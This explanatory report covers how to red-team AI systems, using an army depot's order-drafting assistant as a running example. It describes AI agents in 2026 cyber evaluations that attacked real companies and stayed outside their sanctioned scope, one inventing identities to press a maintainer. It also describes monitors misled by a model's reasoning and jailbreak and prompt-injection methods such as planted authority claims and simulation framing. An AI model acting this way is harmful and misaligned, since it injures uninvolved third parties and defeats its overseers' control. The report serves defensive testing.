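The depot and its testers agree to define the main failure as a false order that reaches the approver because of text planted in a document. Each part of that definition settles a possible dispute.

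An order is false if its part, quantity, supplier or price differs from what the depot's records and the visible document support. It has reached the approver once it appears in her queue, whether or not she signs it. If the failure counted only when she signed, a vigilant approver during the test could make a weak assistant look safe, even though some of the depot's many other approvers will be tired. How often approvers catch false orders needs to be measured separately.

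Testers need a comparison to show that the assistant acted "because of" the planted text. Suppose a quotation offers four fuel pumps, a hidden line in it says to order forty, and the assistant drafts an order for forty. The testers run the same quotation without the hidden line. If the assistant still orders forty, it has probably misread the document, which is a fault worth reporting but not an attack. The testers also log attempts that partly succeed, such as when the model follows the planted text but the order form rejects the quantity. These attempts show which control stopped the attack, and therefore what would happen if somebody removed it.

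The client should define what counts as a false order, and set the failure rate it can tolerate, before seeing any results. Otherwise a project team under pressure to deliver could easily pass by deciding afterwards that the orders were not really false.

### Choosing how much testers can see

Testers usually work at one of three levels of access. At the first level, they submit documents and see only its outputs, the drafts the assistant returns. At the second, they also see the assistant's instructions, the list of tools it can use, the filter rules and the logs. At the deepest level, they can also examine the model's internals, including the numerical weights it learned in training, which lets them calculate attacks instead of guessing at wording.

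Giving testers exactly the same access as the attacker tends to underestimate the danger. The intelligence service in the depot's threat model has months, while the testers may have two weeks. Showing them the instructions makes up for some of the missing time, since a patient attacker might work out or steal much of the same information. However, a dishonest supplier may be unable to find a weakness that testers found only by reading the instructions. Even access to outputs gives testers an advantage over suppliers, who never see the drafts.

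The depot therefore shows its testers only the model's outputs at first, gives them the instructions and logs after several days, and asks them to report the results from each stage separately. It cannot give them access to the model's internals because the developer holds them, though it could if it used a model with publicly available weights.

The terms of access also include how long it lasts. In May 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began ongoing red-teaming of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, rather than a check tied to one product launch. A deployer whose supplier changes the model every few months has good reason to want a similar arrangement.

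The client must also decide which protections stay switched on during the test. The depot keeps its filters on because it will rely on them, and may switch them off later to learn how much they contribute. Developers often test with protections off from the start, to find out the most a malicious user could do with the model. They can remove the classifiers (automated filters that detect and block dangerous requests or actions) but leave the model's safety training in place, or use a "helpful-only" version that lacks the training too. Both are sensible ways to measure a capability, but they make the test more dangerous because containment then depends more on the test environment.

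### Picking the team

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several kinds of red team in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024): members of the public, experts, a mixture of both, and people working with AI. It notes that the quality of the output depends on the team's background and expertise. Members of the public would be a poor choice for the depot because they wouldn't know the parts or the paperwork.

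The depot needs someone who knows how language models respond to planted text, a conventional software tester for the document converter and the order form, and a logistics specialist who can judge whether a false order is plausible. The logistics role is the easiest to overlook, because security firms do not usually employ such specialists. The depot can lend one of its own staff, provided that person did not build the assistant. Everyone who sees real documents needs the right clearance.

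The team may also use an AI agent to write and submit hundreds of variations on a hostile document. The agent will not know the limits agreed in the contract and at the planning meeting, so somebody has to include them in its instructions and set up technical controls that stop it from exceeding them.

### Rules of engagement and legal authority

Rules of engagement set the permitted targets and methods, the conditions for stopping, and who may authorise changes. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) explains that these rules give a test team authority to carry out defined activities without asking for permission each time. They should therefore be specific. If the rules permit testing of "the assistant and associated systems", for example, testers cannot tell whether that includes a supplier portal.

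The list of forbidden targets deserves as much care as the list of permitted ones. The *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), from the US Navy's operational test force (OPTEVFOR), has a section for test planners on systems that are off-limits or that they must not affect. The depot's list includes the live ordering system, the real stock database and every supplier's computers.

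The law is another reason to be precise. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and only someone entitled to control access can give permission. The depot can therefore authorise an attack on its own assistant, but not on a supplier's website or the cloud provider's servers. The model developer's terms of use may also forbid attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. The testers need written consent from each of these companies, or a copy of the relevant part to attack instead.

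Client data is a particular problem in defence. A list of the parts an army is short of reveals which vehicles cannot move, so the depot gives its testers invented stock levels and sample documents. The testers' logs can still be sensitive, since they record which attacks worked. The contract should state where the logs are kept, who may read them, whether the model's developer retains a copy, and when everyone deletes them. If the logs are deleted too soon, breaches that nobody noticed during the test may never be found. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was able to discover a security breach that one of its models had committed during a test in January because it still had the transcripts.

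The depot's testers must stop if a draft order enters the live ordering system, if the test copy connects to an address not on the agreed list, or if real personal data appears in a log. They must also stop if they find signs that someone has already tried the attack for real, because that attempt must then be investigated and further testing could destroy evidence.

Testers cannot leave a serious finding for the final report. The Japanese guide lists confirming the escalation route as one of the preparations for a test. At the depot, testers who produce a false order with little effort phone a named duty officer who has the power to switch off the assistant. She informs the contractor, and also tells the model's developer if the weakness is likely to affect its other customers. If real personal data has leaked, the organisation responsible generally has 72 hours under British data protection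 law to report a breach that puts people at risk, so a tester who waits over a weekend to raise it uses up most of that time.

### The open connection at Irregular

Most of these precautions are ordinary practice in security testing. The incidents of 2026 happened partly because testers had not fully applied them to the AI models under test.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a security evaluation. The models had escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations'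 systems. All three incidents involved test environments from the cyber-evaluation firm Irregular.

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve secret information. Anthropic assumed that the network was closed and told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. They did have access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew this until the July search.

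In one exercise, Irregular's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

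No model had to defeat a barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the runs began, the prompts did not specify which systems were in scope, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to intervene. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have had roughly a 4% chance of including any of them.

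Other developers had used the same contractor, Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had also been affected. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, and had found and used credentials to operate it. The network had again allowed internet access although the prompt had ruled it out.

Meta's disclosure followed on August 6. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the company attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular and acknowledged that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). An unnamed source quoted by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had changed the victim's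 internal systems. Meta did not confirm this account in its statement, but said it was investigating.

After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reasonably cautioned that two cases in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Three more cases emerged within a week of Anthropic's announcement. However, several of the cases involve the same contractor's mistake, so they are weaker evidence of an industry pattern than separate mistakes at the same number of companies would be.

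### Who was responsible

Anthropic wrote that both it and Irregular could have prevented the incidents, and that it was treating the repairs as if they were its own responsibility. Irregular's explanation, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, appeared on August 14. It blames "human oversight" for the clash of names, which the firm's usual background check had missed. It also points out that the models had been given the fictional target's internal addresses and that nothing told them to attack the real site. Anthropic puts more weight on the lack of any limit on where the models could search. The two accounts are compatible, because giving the models those addresses did not forbid them from searching elsewhere.

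The conditions under which Irregular works help explain how such a fault could last. The firm typically runs thousands of simulations on a new model in 48 to 72 hours. It says that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also says that ordinary monitoring tools are of limited help because almost everything a model does in a hacking test looks suspicious. These explanations are plausible, but they describe the service that Irregular sells, and several security specialists were unimpressed. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec said that this seemed like a problem to solve before offering the service.

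Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised the lack of dates, named owners for the repairs and criteria outsiders could use to verify them. The Record pointed out that Irregular gave no total count of incidents. The count matters because Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and argues that later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. That account may fit the cases in which a fictional name matched a real one, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record also reported that Irregular had not said whether it notified the affected third parties. That criticism looks mistaken, because the firm wrote in its post that it had ensured they were notified.

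The victims had not agreed to any of this. The Record raised possible questions under computer misuse and data protection law, and reported that it was unclear whether any authority had opened an investigation. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. The Office of Representative Casar told Anthropic that its response gave no reason to think Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. This criticism is strong because Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. The earliest incident known at the time dated from April.

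While assembling records for an outside review, Anthropic found that its July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. They included an earlier incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident as severe. Testers usually write stop conditions for themselves, but the January case suggests that an agent also needs a working way to abort its task.

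### Whether the models were simply misinformed

Anthropic first suggested that the models had followed instructions while mistaken about where they were. If so, the problem was mainly operational, and a clearer prompt might well have prevented it. The company revised this account in September and now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. It also regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

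The evidence comes partly from re-running the models from points in the original transcripts with some details changed. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but still took offensive actions, stopping only when the evidence that it was real was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when given hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that stopped by itself in the real incident usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the situation, so it may have stopped by chance.

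In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi repeats a critic's charge that the company had also blamed the misconfiguration in a letter to Congress, a claim it later walked back.

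The revision weakens the case for relying on instructions to contain a test. A prompt that forbids certain targets is worth having, and seems to work better on some models than on others, but it cannot replace a closed network.

### AISI's decision to leave the internet on

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in late July that ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. The incident started from AISI's deliberate choice to give the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It assumed that the agents would use the connection only for the task and attack only the simulated networks.

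In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, although it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

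Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they should not be counted as separate incidents. They also don't support a firm comparison between the two models, which ran 43 and 35 times. They do show that the boundary existed mainly in AISI's intentions. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks agents could attack and several they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI doubts that this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also strayed in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

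AISI is mostly responsible here, since it chose the configuration and ran the test. It says open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had not built live monitoring for the evaluation. On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and contained it within about an hour. The agents never broke out of the sandbox, the isolated environment that separated them from AISI's other systems, so testing the sandbox alone would not have revealed a problem.

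AISI stopped the runs quickly but took longer to tell one of the developers involved. OpenAI learned on August 3, six days after the discovery, that its model had taken part. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24 and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. A delay of a few days may be reasonable when nobody yet knows who has been harmed, but a client should decide in advance how long it is prepared to wait.

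### What testers changed afterwards

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations and restarted them under new rules. It asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt the same rules. By default, the test environment has no internet access and connects only to the model, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. Testers first have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They also confirm that the challenge can be solved, because an agent that cannot reach its target is more likely to look elsewhere. In the prompt, they state the scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim about the environment that might be false.

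The rules also require live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor must end the run and alert a person if the model leaves the agreed scope. Monitoring the reasoning alone would be a mistake. When Anthropic tested some new monitors that review transcripts afterwards, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the events as not real. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour, at least in Anthropic's own tests. Some automation is unavoidable. CAISI, the US government's main contact for voluntary model testing, used language models to help look for cheating by models in its evaluations because it found reviewing every transcript by hand infeasible.

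AISI is adding live monitoring, finer network controls in its simulated networks, and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Its staff must now justify internet access each time. AISI is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded manual review and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone can register a matching web address after the scenario is written. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees scope, internet access, credential handling, stop conditions and incident notification with outside testers.

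These organisations still disagree somewhat about internet access. Irregular argues that some scenarios lose their value without it, because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic tests without it by default, and makes exceptions for pre-release models only where it and the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. AISI opened the connection so that agents could download tools, but in such cases a local copy of the tools would often be enough. A test of whether a model can research a target online is harder to contain with local copies.

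The incidents have also led to outside inquiries. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, signed an agreement with Anthropic for an initial eight-week inquiry, with broad access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. AISI also intends to have METR review its case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants such inquiries to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's November 5 report on Anthropic is separate from the inquiry into the breaches and concerns AI's role in the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

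The depot's test is much less dangerous than a hacking evaluation, but its automated attacker could still email a forged quotation to a real supplier. The depot therefore runs a copy of the assistant on a closed network, with a test inbox that cannot send messages and an order queue that places no real orders. The copy can connect only to the model. On the morning of each run, an engineer confirms that an attempt to reach an outside address fails and that no real company shares a name with an invented supplier. Once the duty officer confirms that she can be reached by telephone, the testers submit their first document.

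## How are the tests run, and what do the numbers mean?

Testers attack AI systems by hand, through public competitions, with software that generates attacks, in simulated workplaces where an AI agent can use tools, and by altering the images that a recognition system processes. Many engagements combine several of these methods. Clients most often quote the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the defined failure. This rate depends on how many tries the attackers had, what they could see, and how success was judged, so two correct reports can give rates of 1% and 63% for the same system.

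### Experts working by hand

By October 2024 Microsoft's AI red team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks, and sometimes better. In one operation, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activity, but often complied when the team placed the instructions on top of an image. The attack required no access to the model's internals, and a tester who only typed requests would have missed it.

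Most manual attacks on language models fall into a few types. An attacker may pose as someone with authority over the model, for example by presenting planted text as a new set of rules. Some attackers claim that the situation is fictional or simulated. Others supply fake reasoning, written as if it were the model's own, that ends with approval of the request. An attacker can also approach a forbidden request gradually over several messages, or put it in a form that the safeguards handle badly, such as an image, an encoding or a less common language. The army depot's assistant reads suppliers' documents and drafts orders for spare parts, so a hidden line in one of those documents, written as a notice from the stores department, would be a false claim of authority.

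Skilled people are good at finding failures nobody thought to look for, and at judging whether a failure is serious. Microsoft's team uses language models to grade simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, and brings in specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where automated grading is less reliable.

Manual work is weaker at showing how often a failure happens. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that when a prompt produces a harmful answer, the team may not know how likely it is to do so again, or which similar prompts would also work. The team did make a small measurement by hand when looking for gender bias in an image generator, sending each prompt 50 times and labelling the people in the pictures. But few clients will pay experts to repeat every attack 50 times, and the results also depend on what the experts know. When the team tested Microsoft's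 Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well, but the researchers did not assume the same for less common languages.

### Public competitions

In a competition, a crowd tests the system instead of a few experts, usually for prize money. The US military has used crowds to test medical chatbots, and the largest published contests have tested AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the testing firm Gray Swan AI and UK AISI, describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make 22 models do forbidden things. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. Every model repeatedly showed every kind of forbidden behaviour in the contest.

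A later competition focused on prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 271,588 distinct attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the contest, co-wrote the paper. The organisers reduced the risk of favouritism by hiding the models' names from participants.

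Red-teaming contests produce varied and persistent attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends them particularly for models that already resist known fixed attacks, because human participants keep adapting. However, a few skilled people contribute a disproportionate share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and in four of those groups a single participant had written every attack. The attacks in the largest group presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. With small changes, they worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The models might have looked safer if that participant had not entered.

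Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 sampled attacks from the competition that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and ran them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester with two weeks should therefore start with attacks that have beaten strong models.

Secrecy limits how far defence clients can use crowds of testers. Testers need to see the real paperwork to judge whether a false order would look plausible to an approver, and only people with security clearance can see it.

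### Attacks written by software

Automated tools search for attacks in several ways. Gradient methods use a model's weights to calculate which changes to a text make the model more likely to comply. Other tools have a second language model rewrite a request after each refusal. The crudest approach sends the same request many times, perhaps with random spelling changes, and keeps the most successful attempt. Microsoft's free tool, PyRIT, includes ready-made attack strategies, converters that re-encode a request, and graders that score the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their team used it to move from fully manual testing to testing with automated support.

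A surprising amount of these tools' success comes from repetition. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to an older Llama model 50 times, at a setting that makes answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, a client offered a sophisticated attack tool should ask whether it does better than sending the same request 50 times.

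Many of those 160 requests were not harmful. One asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. The researchers judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests on political activities. Software can run such a list thousands of times without anyone noticing that many of the requests don't test whether a model will help with something harmful.

A stored list of attacks also goes out of date. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for that model, tried them on tasks they had set aside, and succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for.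 The model is now old, but the same gap could appear whenever a supplier tests a new system with an old list of attacks.

### Simulated workplaces for agents

An agent's actions can do harm even when its words look harmless, so testers give it simulated tools and watch what it does with them. CAISI used AgentDojo, a free framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Each test gives the agent a legitimate task and hides a malicious one in data that the agent will read while doing it. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task. The depot's quotation for four pumps, with its hidden line asking for forty, would work as a test of this kind.

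CAISI added more damaging malicious tasks, such as running an untrusted program, copying out a user's files and sending personalised phishing emails. In one group of five tasks, the average success rate was 57%, but that figure combined an innocuous email to a stranger with the theft and deletion of a user's largest files. CAISI recommends reporting the result for each task separately. An average for the depot would likewise give equal weight to a slightly inflated price and a missing brake part.

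In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks worked 4.8% of the time on agents that called simulated tools, 3.1% on agents that operated a screen and mouse, and 2.5% on coding agents. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. The depot's tests should include this condition, because its approver relies on the draft and the reason given for it. An attack that produces a false order with a sensible reason is much worse than one that makes the assistant say it is following new instructions.

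Simulations leave out some features of real attacks. Each attack in that contest had to work in a single turn, so participants could not study the agent's reply and follow up within the same conversation. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. And an agent can complete a task by a route the testers did not intend. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge by finding the solution or a walkthrough online. Automated scoring based only on the final answer would have counted these as successes, even though the model had not used the skill being tested.

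### Fooling image recognition

Defence clients also need tests for software that identifies vehicles or people in pictures. In a digital test, the tester changes the pixels of an image file, often so slightly that a person would not notice. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it is realistic only if an attacker can alter the image between the camera and the software. In a physical test, the tester puts a printed pattern on a real object and photographs it. The pattern has to work at different distances and angles and in different light.

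*Breaking AI to Make it Better* (2025), from the UK's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), describes physical patterns that the specialist firm Advai developed with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. According to Advai's chief executive, the patterns can make a drone's software mistake a van for a tree or miss a vehicle. Advai says it can design them with or without access to a model's internals, and make them resemble existing patterns so that they don't attract attention. The account comes from Advai and DASA, which funded some of the firm's work. It gives a reason to test image recognition against such patterns, but no success rates, distances or names of the systems that they fooled.

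Crude changes are worth testing too. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been built to evade an AI phishing detector. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos. Covering a vehicle with a tarpaulin or mud may be the equivalent for military image-recognition software. Physical trials are expensive, so testers run fewer of them, and a few successful results prove little. If a vehicle with a printed pattern drives past a camera 20 times and the software identifies it correctly each time, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

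### What no failures in 300 attempts shows

Suppose the depot's testers submit 300 hostile documents and none produces a false order. The observed attack success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of working, the chance that all 300 would fail is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. With a higher true rate, a clean result would be even less likely. The 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is therefore about 1%.

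The bound means that if the true rate were above 1%, a test this long would usually have produced at least one failure. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%.

If a test produces no failures, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. To support a threshold of one failure in a thousand, the depot would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no failures. Many reports that an AI system withstood an attack are based on far fewer attempts.

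If any attacks succeed, the report should give a range. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for putting a range around a percentage. If three of the depot's 300 attacks worked, the observed rate would be 1% and the 95% interval would run from about 0.3% to 2.9%. With no successes, the same formula gives an upper limit of 1.3% rather than 1%, because it divides the 5% chance of error between the two ends of the range. The difference is small, but a supplier close to a contractual threshold could pass by choosing the more favourable formula, so the client should name the formula before the test.

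### What happens when an attacker can try again

An attack that works only 1% of the time is likely to succeed at least once if it is tried often enough. A dishonest supplier who sends the depot two documents a week has about 100 chances in a year. The probability that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the probability of at least one success is 63%. In general, if *p* is the chance of success on each try and *K* is the number of independent tries, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

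| Chance of success per try | In 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The depot partly controls how many tries an attacker gets. If a filter detects most hostile documents and staff stop accepting email from a supplier after the first detection, the attacker may get only two or three tries. Improving the filter's alerts could then reduce the danger as much as making the model harder to fool. A test that leaves out what happens after a failed attack won't measure this benefit.

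Reliability matters more to some attackers than the chance to try repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting an attack as successful only if it works on every one of a set number of attempts. An attack with a 50% chance per try will almost certainly work at least once in ten tries, but has only about a one in a thousand chance of working in all ten. The dishonest supplier would be happy with one success in ten. A hostile intelligence service that needs one particular order to go wrong before a deployment would prefer an attack that works every time. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks from their competition failed when rerun, even against the model each had originally beaten.

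### Why repeated versions of one prompt are not independent

These calculations assume that each attempt is independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Suppose the testers write one hidden sentence and produce 300 documents by changing only the part number. If the assistant ignores the sentence in the first document, it will probably ignore it in most of the others. The testers would then have strong evidence about that sentence, but they would know very little about how the assistant handles sentences that a different attacker might write.

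Suppose instead that they write 30 different sentences and place each in ten documents. If the outcome depends entirely on the sentence, they have only 30 observations, and 30 clean results give an upper bound of about 9.5%. If the ten documents for each sentence behave independently, the bound is 1%. The correct bound will lie between these two figures, but readers can't judge where if the report gives only the total of 300. *Cortex* warns that correlated attempts weaken the usual interpretation of a confidence interval. It also counts an adaptive attack, in which the attacker revises the text after each reply, as one trial with a fixed budget rather than many separate attacks.

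Uneven effort also distorts the overall success rate. If testers try one promising document 200 times and succeed 20 times, then try ten other documents ten times each without success, their pooled success rate is 20 out of 300 attempts, or 6.7%. The average of the 11 documents' separate success rates is only 0.9%. Both figures are correct, but the pooled figure mostly reflects the one document the testers tried most often.

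An average success rate can also mislead when someone uses it to predict the effect of repeated attempts. When CAISI tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, 25 attempts would have raised the average to almost exactly 100%. It reached only 80% because some tasks worked easily, while others rarely or never worked however often CAISI repeated them.

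The same is true of a 1% rate at the depot. It could mean that every hostile document has a 1% chance of working each time it is sent, so an attacker gains by resending it. Or it could mean that one document in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Resending a failed document is then useless, but anyone who finds the right wording can use it every time. The two cases also need different fixes, because engineers can study and block one reliable attack more easily than a small random weakness spread across all documents.

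Statistical models can help to separate these cases. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few tries per request to estimate how the chance of success varies between requests, and from that estimates the success rate for a larger number of tries. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, use related methods to estimate how much different sources contribute to the variation in a benchmark score and how hard each question is. These models cannot estimate the success rate of an attack that nobody has tried.

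### One set of results, several success rates

Success rates in the 2026 competition vary greatly with how they are calculated. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The overall rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues used all attempts, which is sensible because an attacker's failures count too, but a supplier could report either number as its attack success rate.

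Published comparisons sometimes mix different definitions of success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack generated 392 answers to each request and counted as a success if the best one was harmful, while the older attack generated only one answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed 98% of the time over 392 tries, so the figures do not show that the new attack was better.

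Results also depend on how much access attackers have. Participants in the 2026 competition could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly what action they had to make the agent take. Few real attackers would know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable with respect to attackers' knowledge, but a more skilled or better-funded attacker could still do better than the average participant, as CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% suggests.

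The competitions' results are also not directly comparable. In the 2025 contest, hidden instructions in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, against 5.7% for direct requests in the chat. In the 2026 contest, no model had an overall attack success rate above 8.5%. Models may have improved, but the scenarios, participants and conditions for success also changed.

A useful result for the depot might read: "Attackers who could submit documents and see the draft orders, but not the assistant's instructions, wrote 40 separate attacks and could revise each one up to 25 times. Two produced a false order." A client can compare the attackers' access and number of attempts with its threat model, which it couldn't do if the report gave only "a success rate of 5%".

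### Who decides whether an attack worked

When there are thousands of outputs, testers usually leave the first decision to a grader, a program that labels each output as a failure or not. A grader may search for refusal phrases, or it may be another AI model that applies written criteria. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many of the others took their criteria from an existing dataset or grader.

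Wan and colleagues gave eight graders the same 1,040 answers, which two older Llama models had produced under an automated attack. The graders' estimates of the attack's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across the two models, while a person who labelled every answer found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Two of the graders disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, although the human labels showed hardly any difference. OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged 45 answers, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. It also missed 35 of the 48 answers that the person had labelled as successful attacks, partly because it has no category for misinformation.

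Even a grader with a much better catch rate can produce a misleading total when real failures are rare. Suppose the depot's testers use software to generate 10,000 draft orders from hostile documents, and 100 of the orders (1%) are false. The grader catches 90% of the false orders and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False orders | 90 | 10 | 100 |
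| Harmless orders | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 585 drafts, but only 90 of them, or 15%, are real failures. A report that relied on the grader would give a failure rate of 5.85%, almost six times the true figure. Harmless orders so outnumber false ones that 5% of the 9,900 harmless orders is 495 drafts, far more than the 90 caught among the 100 false ones. The assumed 5% false-alarm rate is not especially harsh, since OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the harmless answers in the test by Wan and colleagues.

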